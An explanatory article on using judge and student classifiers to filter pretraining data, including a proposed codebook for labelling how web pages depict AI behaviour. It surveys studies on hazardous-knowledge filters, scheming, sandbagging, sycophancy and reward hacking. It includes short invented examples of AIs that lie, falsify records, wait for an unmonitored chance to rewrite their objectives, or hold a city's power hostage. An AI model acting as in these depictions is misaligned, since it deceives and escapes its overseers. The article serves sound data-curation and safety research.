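The cheapest language models are now affordable judges for a billion pages. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut Luna's price by roughly 80% in July 2026, so the same job would have cost about $500,000 before the cut. But corpora can be much larger than a billion pages. Reading FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens with Haiku would cost $750,000, more than the $476,000 compute contract for all the pretraining runs in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*.

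Researchers may also not trust the cheapest model's labels. Having Fable label 460,000 pages, the size of FineWeb's labelled sample, would cost about $1,840. Researchers can then train a small model to reproduce those labels, which is called distillation, and run it on the remaining pages.

### From a sample to a filtered corpus

The whole process has seven steps.

1. Sample pages from the corpus, adding extra ones that are likely to belong to the category.
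2. Prompt the judge with the definitions and have it label the sample.
3. Have people label some of the same pages, and revise the prompt where the judge goes wrong.
4. Train the student on the judge's labels.
5. Choose a threshold for the student's scores.
6. Run the student on the whole corpus and store the scores.
7. Have people label new pages from both sides of the threshold, and return to an earlier step if there are too many errors.

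Storing the scores lets a researcher change the threshold later at no cost. Changing a definition means going back to step 2.

The FineWeb team used distillation to find educational pages. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, scored 460,000 random pages from one Common Crawl snapshot on a scale from 0 to 5. It awarded points criterion by criterion, which worked better than a single rating. The team focused the prompt on grade-school and middle-school knowledge to avoid favouring highly technical pages.

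The team trained the student on 410,000 of these scores. They left the encoder unchanged and fitted only a linear formula to its output. They chose a threshold by comparing language models trained on the text kept at different thresholds. A minimum score of 3 gave the best balance across tests and cut the corpus from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

On the other 50,000 pages, the student's F1 was 82%. This was calculated using Llama's scores as the correct answers, so it measures how well the student imitates Llama. If Llama had labelled every tutoring company's advertisement as a lesson, a student that did the same would have had a higher F1 than one that labelled them correctly.

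*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) used distillation to sort pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. AI is not one of the topics. A short story about a robot would have creative writing as its format, and its topic would depend on what happens in it.

The prompt for the judge, Llama-3.1-405B, listed the categories in a new random order for each page, because an option's position can affect how likely a model is to choose it. The prompt also included five worked examples of borderline pages. The judge had to start its answer with a category's letter, so the team could read off the probability of each letter. They trained the student on these probabilities instead of on the winning letter alone. When the judge gives a page 60% for press release and 40% for news article, the student learns that the two formats are similar.

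The student model had 140 million parameters. It was trained first on a million labels from a small Llama model, then on 80,000 from a much larger one. The first round helped most with the hardest categories. It raised accuracy on the worst format from 74.1% to 80.5%, and average accuracy across formats from 90.2% to 91.8%. Average accuracy for topics was 93.5%.

These figures cover only pages that the judge labelled with at least 75% confidence, which excludes 14% of pages for topics and 21% for formats. Accuracy on all pages is probably lower. Even on the included pages, reshuffling the options and examples changed 2% of the judge's topic labels and 3% of its format labels, which limits how closely a student can match the judge.

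An average score can also be high when results on rare categories are poor. The student models in *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), which label single lines of web text by quality, have an F1 of about 0.80 when every line counts equally, but between 0.63 and 0.67 when every category does.

Classifiers built for other purposes can change how much text about AI ends up in a corpus. Wettig and colleagues compared two quality filters on the same web text, 1.9% of which was creative writing. The DCLM filter raised that share to 5.4%, and FineWeb's educational filter lowered it to 1.3%. Since Tice and colleagues trained their models on DCLM text, their corpus may have contained a higher proportion of fiction about AI than the unfiltered web text.

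### Finding enough examples of something rare

Random sampling suits educational pages because they are fairly common. If one page in 1,000 showed an AI deceiving people, a random sample of 460,000 would contain only about 460 such pages, spread across film reviews, forum posts and novels. Researchers therefore enrich the sample with pages found with a keyword list or an early classifier.

*DEMUN* (2026), a project to find music notation in scanned library pages, shows how much a first filter can raise the share of relevant pages. Its filter flagged about 100,000 of 4 million pages, and some 1,500 of those contained music. The share of pages with music rose 40-fold, from 0.0375% in the full set to 1.5% among the flagged pages.

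A student trained on an enriched sample gives scores that are too high for the corpus. Suppose half of the sample belongs to the category, but only 1% of the corpus does. If the scores are accurate probabilities for the sample, a researcher can correct them with odds:

true odds = score odds × (corpus odds ÷ sample odds)

Half the pages in the sample belong to the category, but only 1% of the pages in the corpus do. A score of 0.9 therefore means odds of 9 to 1 in the sample but 9 to 99 in the corpus, which is about an 8% chance that the page belongs to the category. A page would need a score of 0.99 to have a 50% chance.

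This correction assumes that enrichment changed how many pages of each kind are in the sample, but not what those pages are like. Enrichment by keyword search violates that assumption. If every example of a deceptive AI contains "AI" or "robot", the student may learn to rely on those words and will tend to miss the same stories as the keyword list. If the negative examples come from the same search, the student isn't trained on pages such as recipes or football reports, so its scores on them are unpredictable. Adding random pages to the sample solves this problem but does little to reduce the reliance on keywords.

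Pages from the same site also provide less information than the same number of pages from different sites, because they resemble one another. Ostendorff tested ten classifiers for quality or topic and found that 43% to 62% of the variation in page scores was between sites. At 50%, a sample of 1,000 pages with ten from each site gives about as much information about the average score as 180 pages from different sites. Researchers should also put all of a site's pages in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the student can do well on the test by recognising the site.

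### A filter for hazardous biology

EleutherAI built its filter to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. The filter targeted proxy knowledge, such as laboratory techniques in virology, which is not dangerous in itself but overlaps with what a weapon maker would need to know. The team started with 24,453 scientific papers that experts had placed in this category and 66,360 papers on general biology.

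The first stage was a blocklist. Llama 3.3 70B extracted scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text from 15,231 of the hazardous papers, then checked that each term was relevant on its own. The final list had 6,178 terms. Of the 410 million pretraining documents, 8.42% contained at least two of these terms and went on to the second stage.

The second stage was a student model built on ModernBERT-large, an encoder that can read up to 8,192 tokens at a time. Most of its 198,184 training documents were expert-labelled scientific papers or rewritten versions of papers. The team had a small Llama model turn papers into lectures, exams and articles, because hazardous knowledge on the web could take any of those forms. Only about 60,000 of the training documents were web pages labelled by a judge model, Llama 3.3 70B. Of all the training documents, 34% were on target.

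The blocklist's reported recall of 98% is little evidence of its recall on ordinary web pages. Recall was 98.02% on papers and rewritten papers. Adding the web pages labelled by Llama raised it to 98.21%, but those pages were in the test set only because they had matched the blocklist, so the blocklist couldn't miss any.

Llama judged about 11% of the roughly 75,000 matching web pages to be on target, which gives an idea of the blocklist's precision on the web. If these pages were typical, nearly nine in ten of the web pages that reached the classifier were false alarms. Precision was higher on the test sets, at 44% to 58%, because hazardous documents were much more common there.

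Running both stages on all the training text would use 0.83% as much computation as training the language model. Large models used about two-thirds of that computation to label and rewrite the student's training documents. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips.

Adding the classifier to the blocklist made little difference to what the language models learned about hazardous biology. The average score on two tests of this knowledge was 39.7% without filtering, 29.9% with the blocklist alone and 30.5% with both stages throughout training. General knowledge scores were 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with the blocklist alone and 57.4% with both stages. The classifier therefore seems to have saved some useful text without teaching the models much more hazardous biology, though the differences are small. For the two main filtered models, only the blocklist was applied to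 the 500 billion tokens of pretraining text, and the classifier was used for just one of them, on the 50 billion tokens that followed.

### A missed page stays missed

In a two-stage filter, a relevant page has to get through both stages:

overall recall = recall of stage 1 × recall of stage 2 on the pages that stage 1 passed

If 100 pages in a corpus show an AI deceiving people and a keyword list passes 80 of them to a classifier that catches 90% of such pages, the classifier will find 72. Lowering its threshold can raise the total to 80 at most, because the other 20 pages never reach the classifier. Testing the classifier only on pages that passed the keyword list will still show 90% recall, because the test leaves out those 20 pages.

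Adding a third stage lowers recall further. Three stages that each catch 90% of the relevant pages they receive have overall recall of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, but filtering at a low threshold saves money only if its model ranks pages well.

*WebOverlay* (2026) describes a case where it didn't, in detecting pop-ups and other overlays from images of web pages. The researchers put a low-compute detector in front of their main model and measured how many pages the detector passed on and how many human-labelled overlays it missed.

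| First-stage threshold | Pages passed on | Overlays missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 98.9% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 88.6% | 5.0% |
| 0.30 | 62.6% | 21.0% |
| 0.40 | 46.7% | 31.0% |
| 0.50 | 36.4% | 39.8% |

Halving the main model's work would have lost nearly a third of the overlays. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a Russian language model, describes much better results in a search for web pages rich in facts. Running its 8-billion-parameter student model on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. Lighter filters first cut the corpus to about 5% of its size, and the full cascade kept about 95% of relevant documents while using less than a tenth of the compute.

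Measuring first-stage misses directly is hard when the category is rare. The DEMUN project would have had to check all 4 million scanned pages to count the music its first filter missed. The Alice team found an easier way to look for gaps in its corpus. It searched the web for pages that helped answer benchmark questions, then checked what had happened to each one. Of these pages, 41% had never been in the raw corpus, filters had discarded another 24%, and 35% remained. Someone building a corpus of AI stories could do the same with a list of known stories.

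Overall accuracy can't replace this kind of check, because if one page in 1,000 belongs to a category, a filter that rejects every page is 99.9% accurate. *CascadeFilter* (2026) presents a way to choose the thresholds of several stages together, but its accuracy guarantee doesn't cover recall or performance on the rarer class.

### Choosing a threshold

EleutherAI's classifier removed any document that scored above 0.0105. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) chose a threshold of 0.939 for Anthropic's filter, which targets information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The two thresholds can't be compared, even though both scales run from 0 to 1, because each depends on the model, its training sample and how it combines scores from different parts of a document.

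Chen and colleagues chose their threshold by training language models on text filtered at different thresholds, then testing the models on weapons and other subjects. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on questions related to weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. It caused no significant drop on the other tests.

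Few researchers can afford to train a set of language models just to choose a threshold. EleutherAI chose a threshold that removed about 5% of documents from the later stage of training. The Edu-QuRating team kept documents that scored above the median on all three of its quality measures. Rules like these control how much text is left, so they don't work for an audit, which is meant to measure the share of pages in the category.

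To get high recall, a researcher can label a random sample of pages and choose the highest score threshold at which the classifier still catches, for example, 95% of the relevant ones. If it catches 95 of 100 relevant pages, its true recall could still plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. Finding those 100 pages would mean labelling about 100,000 random pages if the category makes up one page in 1,000.

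### Which errors the student copies

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A version without the usual refusals wrote the harmful documents by answering questions about weapons, and the standard version wrote the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. On this test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet given a written definition of harmful content had an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples had an F1 of 0.94.

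The small model needed little enough compute to scan the whole corpus. Chen and colleagues also tried using the prompted model as a second check, but this made the filter worse. Language models trained on the resulting text did slightly better on the weapons questions, when the filter was meant to make them do worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that the synthetic documents were too different from real ones, and that training examples could teach the small model distinctions that are hard to describe in a prompt. A prompted model's high score on synthetic documents is therefore weak evidence that it can label real web pages.

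A student can average out some of a judge's mistakes. If a judge mislabels 10% of pages at random, about 900 of 1,000 similar stories about treacherous AIs will have the right label. The student learns to flag all of them, so it can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. The changes that Wettig and colleagues saw when they reshuffled the options may partly be random mistakes like these.

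Random errors cause more trouble when the category is rare. If one page in 1,000 belongs to it and the language model wrongly flags 1% of the rest, there will be about ten false examples for every true one. The classifier can still learn the category if the false examples are scattered across many kinds of page, because 99 of every 100 recipes, for example, will have the right label. But it needs enough true examples to detect what they have in common.

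The student learns the judge's systematic errors. If the judge labels every satirical article about a robot uprising as a serious threat, the student will learn to do the same, and more labels from that judge will only reinforce the mistake. Comparing the student's labels with the judge's won't reveal the mistake because both models make it, so a person has to read the pages to find it.

A student can also pick up shortcuts that its judge doesn't use. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) planted seven false facts in training text in two ways, then trained a simple classifier on word counts to tell the two kinds of text apart. It was right 89.3% of the time when the classifier's training data included texts on all seven facts, but only 59.6% of the time on texts about a fact it hadn't seen, compared with 50% for guessing.

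The same researchers found that Llama Guard, a small safety classifier, flagged 48.8% of prudent financial advice and 18.3% of good medical advice as harmful, while a GPT-4o judge flagged none of either. Llama Guard seemed to flag advice for its subject rather than for any harm in it.

Student models that do about equally well on standard measures can still make different mistakes. The Alice team trained two such students, with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the same judge labels. The two ranked documents differently, especially those that the larger student scored above 0.8. Adding those documents to the language models' training corpus gave the most consistent improvement, so the smaller student had been rejecting valuable text.

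Active learning selects the pages whose labels are likely to improve the student most. A researcher trains a first student, runs it on unlabelled pages and sends those that score near the threshold to the judge or to people for labelling. If the threshold is 0.5, an article about a factory robot that injured a worker might score 0.48, and labelling it would improve the student more than labelling a clearly unrelated page, such as another recipe. The researcher then retrains the student with the new labels and repeats the process.

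Choosing pages near the threshold won't find pages that the student confidently gets wrong. If the student gives a story about a murderous house a score of 0.001, that story won't be chosen. Each round should therefore also include some random pages and some found by other methods. The test set has to stay separate and random, because the pages chosen for active learning are unusually difficult.

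### A classifier for depictions of AI

Vocabulary is less useful for identifying how a page depicts AI than for identifying hazardous biology. A page about growing viruses contains technical terms that are rare elsewhere, but a story in which an AI lies to its makers may use nearly the same words as one in which it admits a mistake. "The ship's computer refused to open the airlock" could describe a murder if the captain is trapped outside, or a rescue if a confused passenger is trying to leave without a spacesuit. A fastText model would probably do badly at this, even though Ostendorff says a fastText copy of FineWeb's educational classifier is about as accurate as the original.

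There is also no collection of expert-labelled documents like the one EleutherAI started with. The synthetic documents from Tice and colleagues could fill part of the gap. Each question they are based on has an average of 2,780 documents with the misaligned action and 2,815 with the aligned one. Because every scenario comes with both labels, a student classifier couldn't do well just by recognising the subject. But real web pages are messier, and the failure of Anthropic's two-step filter is a good reason to include real pages in both training and testing.

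The test should also include stories unlike those in the training set. For instance, a researcher could leave every page about the Terminator films out of training, then check whether the student recognises the machines in those pages as hostile. If its accuracy drops sharply, it has probably learned the names of famous robots instead of how they behave.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a classifier trained to label depictions of AI in web text. Tice and colleagues used only a keyword list. Chen and colleagues suggested filtering out papers that describe effective ways for AIs to misbehave and documents that encourage such misbehaviour, but left this to future work.

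*ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) studied discussions about AI in education communities on Reddit. After a keyword search, a language model checked the relevance of 186,305 records that had matched only "AI" or "LLM". An audit found that the model had trouble with careers in AI, promotions for AI tools and brief mentions of cheating in posts by teachers, so the researchers added these cases to the prompt for a second pass. The model judged only relevance, not how a record portrayed AI.

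At current prices, researchers may not need to train a student to label depictions. A small student could use a low threshold to find pages about AI, and a judge could then label how each page portrays it. If the student passed on 10% of a billion pages, reading them would cost about $5,000 with Haiku, or $100,000 with the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5. The student would only have to recognise the subject, which is easier than labelling the portrayal. It would still have to learn from its training examples that a house can be an AI, or it would not pass the story about the murderous house to the judge.

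## Labels for how a text depicts AI behaviour and disposition

A judge model can label how pages portray AI only if someone tells it what the labels mean. "Negative" is a poor label because it merges at least five things:

- what the AI does, such as following an order, refusing it or lying about it
- what goals the AI has, or how it is disposed to act later
- how much harm results
- whether a person directed the harm
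- whether the author approves of the AI's conduct

Behaviour and goals are easy to confuse. In one test question that Tice and colleagues wrote for their pretraining experiment, an AI seems to have an unmonitored chance to rewrite its own training objectives, but it estimates a 73% chance that the situation is a test. The AI leaves the objectives alone in both possible answers. It does so in the aligned answer because rewriting them would violate its instructions, and in the misaligned answer because someone would probably catch it, though it stays ready for a better chance. A labeller who recorded only behaviour would give both answers the same label.

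*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that examples of real chatbots in pretraining text overwhelmingly show them behaving well, while discussions of future superintelligent AI focus heavily on misalignment. A model trained on both could learn that an AI assistant is good, or that it is only pretending to be. Either character would behave the same way during alignment training, so the training couldn't correct the model if it had learned the wrong one. Checking the paper's claim about pretraining text would require separate labels for how present-day AIs behave and how writers expect future AIs to behave.

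### Threatening but not misaligned

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) groups the risks of AI partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, a user tells the AI to do harm, against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend. In a mistake, the AI doesn't know that its actions will cause harm, as when it overloads a power line without knowing that the line needs repair. Structural risks come from interactions between many people, organisations and AI systems, where no single one is at fault.

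A depiction can be called threatening if it shows or predicts AI doing serious harm to people, including to their livelihoods. A misaligned AI pursues its own goals against the legitimate intent of its developers and users. Five invented plots show how a depiction can be threatening without involving a misaligned AI, and vice versa.

| Plot | Threatening | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| A drone bombs the barracks its army selected | Yes | No |
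| Translation software puts 300 translators out of work | Yes | No |
| A hiring tool scores women lower for the same CV | Yes | Depends on the definition |
| A chatbot praises chapter nine of a novel it hasn't read, which has eight chapters | No | Yes |
| A mining robot locks up its owner to stop him crushing other robots for fun | Arguable | Yes |

The drone and the translation software do exactly what their users want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that an aligned AI with general intelligence would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by people, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. An essay making this argument depicts AI as both aligned and threatening.

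The hiring tool is hard to label because people disagree about what an AI has to know or want before it counts as misaligned. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" very broadly, to include cases where a model has learned an "instinctive" bias, so they could count the tool as misaligned. Under the narrower definition, it is a faulty product with no goals of its own. The narrower definition seems better for labelling web text, because the worry is that a model will learn to play a character with its own agenda, and a report about skewed CV scores contains no such character.

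The chatbot deceives its user without causing harm. Shah and colleagues require harm for misalignment, so their definition would exclude this page, even though someone looking for depictions of deceptive AI would want it.

The mining robot acts against its owner's wishes for reasons most readers would share. If "misaligned" meant "bad", the label would depend on whether the labeller sided with the robot. Labelling the robot's conduct as misaligned and recording the author's approval separately is more consistent.

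### The four groups in the alignment pretraining study

Tice and colleagues used a much simpler scheme for the 529 documents they labelled by hand. Their four groups were documents unrelated to AI, neutral discussion of AI, discussion of misalignment, and rare natural examples of aligned AI.

This definition of misalignment covers any intelligent non-human entity in conflict with humans, so the Martians in *The War of the Worlds* would qualify, although they have no developers whose intentions they could violate. The mining robot would also qualify, as would the imaginary rival species in the podcast transcript that the filter removed. The chatbot with the imaginary chapter might not, because nobody in that plot is in conflict.

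This breadth makes sense for an experiment meant to remove nearly every portrayal of a hostile artificial mind. But it would be misleading in an audit of how the web portrays AI, because a website about alien invasion films would raise the count of misaligned AIs.

The 529 documents are a small reference set, and the team did not label its training corpus this way. The team's description of positive examples as rare is therefore not an estimate of how common such pages are on the web.

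### Categories, scales and attributes

A flat scheme like this one puts each document in exactly one category. Labellers can learn it quickly, and a student classifier needs only one output. But the drone story doesn't clearly fit "unrelated", "neutral", "misalignment" or "positive", so two labellers could understand it in the same way and still choose different categories.

An ordinal scale replaces the categories with ranked scores. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a judge model scored other models' answers from 0 (most misaligned) to 9 (most aligned), and answers below 3 counted as misaligned. More than 95% of the original model's answers counted as aligned. Models trained on wrong advice about topics such as cars or careers gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time.

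Such scores are hard to interpret without the instructions given to the judge. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) used a 0-to-100 scale that runs in the opposite direction, with higher scores meaning more misalignment, and counted answers scoring at least 70 as misaligned. They also had the judge score each answer's coherence, because incoherent answers can look misaligned.

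The main weakness of rating depictions of AI on a single scale is that middle scores are ambiguous. A chatbot that tells a harmless lie and an honest hiring tool whose biased scores keep hundreds of women from getting a job might both get a 5 out of 10, for unrelated reasons. A scale is more useful when it measures one property. Labellers can rank harm from none to serious without deciding whether a lie is worse than a biased score.

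The third option is to record several attributes separately. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks taken from published documents, classifies each risk by the entity that causes it, whether the harm is intentional, and when it happens. Of 1,725 potential risks, its compilers could classify 1,480, or 86%. Another 136 didn't contain enough information, and 87 didn't fit the definition of a risk. Labellers of web text also need an "unclear" option, because a forum post saying "the robots are coming for us" contains even less information than these descriptions, which came from documents about AI risk.

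Separate attributes can also be combined to define a more complex category. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, which requires both misalignment and concealment. An AI that openly ignores an instruction is therefore misaligned but not scheming. The team analysed more than 183,420 transcripts of AI conversations that people had posted on X. They scored reports out of 9, kept those with at least 5, and merged duplicates, which left 698 incidents. They called these "scheming-related" because some showed only one of the two attributes, so 698 is not a count of scheming cases.

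More attributes mean more chances to make a mistake. If a labeller answers each of five questions correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all five answers will be right on only about 77% of pages (0.95^5). But researchers can combine separate answers into broad categories later, whereas splitting a "negative" category means rereading every page in it. This makes attributes the better choice for a reference set, even if the final classifier predicts only a few broad labels.

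### A codebook for depictions of AI

A codebook is a set of written instructions for labellers, who may be people or judge models. A codebook for depictions of AI could have five questions.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| How does the AI behave? | As intended, against intent, both, not shown, unclear |
| What goals does it have? | As intended, against intent, both, not stated, unclear |
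| How much harm does it do or threaten? | None, minor, serious, unclear |
| Did a person direct the harm? | Yes, no, no harm, unclear |
| What does the author think of the AI's conduct? | Approves, disapproves, neither, unclear |

The answers to the first two questions determine the main label. A page is *aligned* if its AI acts or is disposed to act as intended, and *misaligned* if its AI acts or is disposed to act against that intent to pursue other goals. It is *mixed* if it gives real attention to both kinds of conduct, by one AI or several. It is *neutral* if it shows neither, like a paper on the electricity use of data centres. It is *unclear* if the text is too vague for any of these labels.

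*Threatening* is a separate yes-or-no label for serious harm, and it can accompany any other label. For example, a drone that obeys its army can be labelled both aligned and threatening.

Labellers also need rules for cases where the definitions leave room for argument.

1. **Just causes.** An AI that openly refuses an order to hurt someone is aligned, because the order isn't legitimate. An AI that deceives people, seizes control or attacks them on its own initiative is misaligned, even if the author presents its cause as just.
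2. **Criminal users.** An AI that merely carries out a criminal's order isn't acting on a legitimate intention, but it isn't pursuing goals of its own either. Label it neutral and threatening if the harm is serious, and record that a person directed it.
3. **Mistakes.** An honest error or a learned bias isn't misalignment unless the text gives the AI a contrary goal.
4. **Hidden motives.** Good behaviour that serves as cover for a contrary goal is misaligned. An AI that considers a bad action and rejects it on principle is aligned.
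5. **Predictions.** Conduct that an author predicts, imagines or warns about counts in the same way as conduct that has happened. Record whether it is fiction separately.
6. **Passing mentions.** Ignore a depiction if deleting it would leave the page's account of AI essentially unchanged. One joke about Skynet doesn't make a product manual mixed.
7. **Other minds.** Label golems, aliens and similar beings if the project includes them, but mark them as non-AI so that researchers can exclude them later.

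The first rule is the most debatable. Labellers judge the robot by its methods, which avoids most arguments about whether a fictional uprising was justified. But someone could reasonably label the mining robot aligned, because its owner has no legitimate interest in crushing robots for fun.

Here are three invented passages to try the codebook on. The first is from an essay on AI safety:

> A scheming model would pass every test we gave it and wait. Once it controlled the power grid, it could cut off a city until we met its demands. We should offer models fake chances to misbehave now, while we can still switch off any that take them.

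The second is from a short story:

> The kitchen robot told Mr Oduya that the salt had run out. There were two bags behind the flour. The robot had taken his blood pressure that morning, and it knew he would only argue.

The third is from a local news report:

> The depot's new scheduling AI cut waiting times by a third in May. In June, it began recording late lorries as on time to improve its own score. The company has dismissed eleven dispatchers, whose work the system now does.

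| | Safety essay | Kitchen robot | Depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Against intent | Against intent | Both |
| Goals | Against intent | As intended | Both |
| Harm | Serious | None | Serious |
| Directed by a person | No | No harm | Yes |
| Author's view | Disapproves | Unclear | Neither |
| Label | Misaligned, threatening | Misaligned | Mixed, threatening |

The essay gets the same label as a thriller in which a model cuts off a city's power, because both describe a scheming AI. The essay author's wish to prevent the scheming belongs in the answer to the fifth question. If developers removed every page with the main label "misaligned", they would lose the essay too. They could keep the essay by filtering on the fifth answer as well, as long as the judge can recognise disapproval.

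The kitchen robot wants Mr Oduya to be healthy, but it lies to him about the salt. A question from Tice and colleagues presents a similar conflict, in which a medical AI knows of a better treatment but isn't authorised to recommend it. The misaligned answer is to pretend, for the patient's sake, that it has that authority. A judge model that relied on the AI's motives alone would label both cases incorrectly.

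The depot's AI does useful work in May and falsifies records in June, so neither "aligned" nor "misaligned" would be accurate on its own. The dispatchers lost their jobs because the company chose to dismiss them, not because the AI lied about the lorries. The company could have dismissed them even if the AI had been honest.

Real pages can be vaguer than these passages. One page that Tice and colleagues filtered out opens by praising AI for diagnosing cancer and giving a voice to people who can't speak, then calls badly applied AI "dangerous snake oil". In the published extract, no AI has goals of its own, and the trouble comes from people using AI for the wrong job. Two careful labellers could disagree about whether the praise is specific enough to make the page aligned rather than neutral.

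### What a text depicts and what training on it does

The codebook produces content labels, which describe what is on a page. An effect label would describe how training on that page changes a model, which is what developers ultimately care about. Several experiments have found that the two can differ.

Bakman and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on answers that were appropriate in their original setting, such as choosing farm animals for breeding by sex. Before training, they removed the answers that a judge model classified as misaligned, generally less than 1%. They then tested the models on questions about equal treatment of men and women. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. Misaligned answers about privacy also rose after training on advice to preserve and share research data.

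Mixing in general safety examples didn't reliably fix the privacy problem, even when they outnumbered the original training examples four to one. Adding good examples from the affected subject did. The experiment shows that checking each document separately can miss a serious problem with the whole set. However, its training texts were questions and answers written for the purpose, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary web pages cause this kind of problem.

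Text in which AI does nothing unusual can also change a model's behaviour. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of one model on sets of documents that gave different reasons for people's use of chatbots. Users in one set mostly wanted to help other people, while those in another mostly wanted to exploit other people, for example by using an AI-written literature review to mislead funders. The model trained on the exploitative set attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other versions.

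That model was also less trusting in a game where it could send up to $10 to another player, who might return some of the money. It sent an average of $0.08 when the other player was a person with a record of exploiting others, and $7.19 when the other player was a random device with the same record. Kumar and colleagues got a different pattern of beliefs and behaviour when they trained on text about misaligned AI, so the distrust was not a general reaction to negative documents about AI.

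Under the codebook, a page about someone using an obedient chatbot to mislead funders is neutral, so a filter that removes depictions of misaligned AI would keep it. The question about human direction is worth asking even when the AI behaves normally, because the answer would at least show that a person directed the chatbot to help with the deception.

An author's warning may not stop a model from learning what it warns about, either. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on documents that presented false facts as true, to make the models believe them. Clear notices that the documents were false weakened the resulting beliefs only when the facts were egregious, even though the models could recognise the notices when asked about them. Training stopped implanting the beliefs when the researchers explicitly told the model to pretend that the information was true.

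Those documents concerned facts, and training on warnings about conduct may have a different effect. Still, it would be unwise to assume that the safety essay is harmless training text because its author disapproves of scheming. Assuming it is harmful would also be unwise, since a model trained on many documents about misaligned AI can be well behaved after post-training.

### Forecasting the effect

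In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the effects of training before it took place. They built more than 5,000 forecasting questions from 17 models, 32 sets of training conversations and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. For each question, a forecaster estimated the probability that training a given model on a given set would significantly increase one kind of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

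Simply asking a leading model for the probability worked badly. The team scored each forecaster by the chance that it would give a higher probability to a case where the misbehaviour emerged than to one where it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and the 17 leading models they tried scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A judge model that can identify what is in a text may therefore be unable to predict the effect of training on it.

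Their own forecaster scored 0.80. It used four numbers: how often that misbehaviour had emerged in earlier training runs (α), how coherently the data pushed towards it (γ), how broadly the data pushed towards misbehaviour in general (B), and how often the model misbehaved that way before training (b). A language model supplied γ and B after reading a sample of the conversations. The forecaster combined the four in a logistic regression,

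probability = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b,

with weights (w) fitted to the results of earlier runs. Without the two ratings that came from reading the data, the score fell to 0.74.

Chen, Lee and colleagues then used the forecasts to filter training data. In each round, the forecaster predicted which kinds of misbehaviour the data would cause, and a classifier given these predictions removed the conversations that showed those behaviours. The process stopped when no predicted risk was above its normal level for harmless data. For comparison, the same classifier also filtered the data without a forecast.

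This comparison did not cleanly test effect labels against content labels, because the classifier without a forecast also had to judge whether training on many similar conversations would contribute to misalignment. A pure content classifier would only have to recognise flattery or deliberately poor work.

The first test used 1,000 conversations, of which 500 were harmless, 250 contained sycophantic business advice and 250 contained sandbagging (deliberately poor work) on coding tasks.

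| Classifier | F1 | Sandbagging found |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 0.66 | 2% |
| No forecast, neutral wording | 0.68 | 9% |
| With forecast | 0.75 | 21% |

The original prompt listed warning signs such as unfounded confidence and sycophantic framing, which fit sycophancy much better than sandbagging. Removing the list raised the share of sandbagging cases detected from 2% to 9%. The forecast helped more than the new wording, but the classifier still missed nearly four in five cases. Examples in a codebook could have the same side effect as the list. A judge given only examples of violent robots might overlook a robot that quietly does its job badly.

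The next test used 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot training data. The forecast-based filter removed 24.4% of them, and the classifier without a forecast removed 10.9%. For all four models tested, training on the forecast-filtered data led to the smallest increase in misaligned multiple-choice answers, or tied for the smallest. To check whether using less data alone explained this result, the researchers also removed an equal number of conversations at random. The figures are average increases in misaligned answers, in percentage points.

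| Model | No filtering | Forecast filter | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

On GPT-4.1, deleting conversations at random worked better than using the forecast to choose which to delete. Most of the gains from the forecast were tiny. In longer simulated conversations, a judge scored how concerning GPT-4.1's behaviour was from 1 to 10. The average was 2.95 without filtering, 2.94 with the plain classifier and 2.91 with the forecast, and these differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

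The forecast filter did better when there were more conversations to filter out. When 10% of the conversations were deliberately sycophantic, it reduced the added misalignment by 26% on one model and 59% on another, compared with no filtering. These results all come from conversations used for fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate the assistant's replies. Nobody has shown that the method works for web pages about AI in pretraining. For now, to measure the effect of a content label, researchers have to train models with and without the pages that carry it.

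### Removing the explanation along with the behaviour

Even a filter that perfectly removed text about misaligned AI might do harm, because such text often explains why the behaviour is bad. If a developer removes every page about reward hacking, the model may still discover during later training that it can score well by tampering with a test. Having read nothing about reward hacking, the model could be less able to recognise the tampering as a problem, or to tell a permitted shortcut from cheating. It would also be less useful for research on reward hacking.

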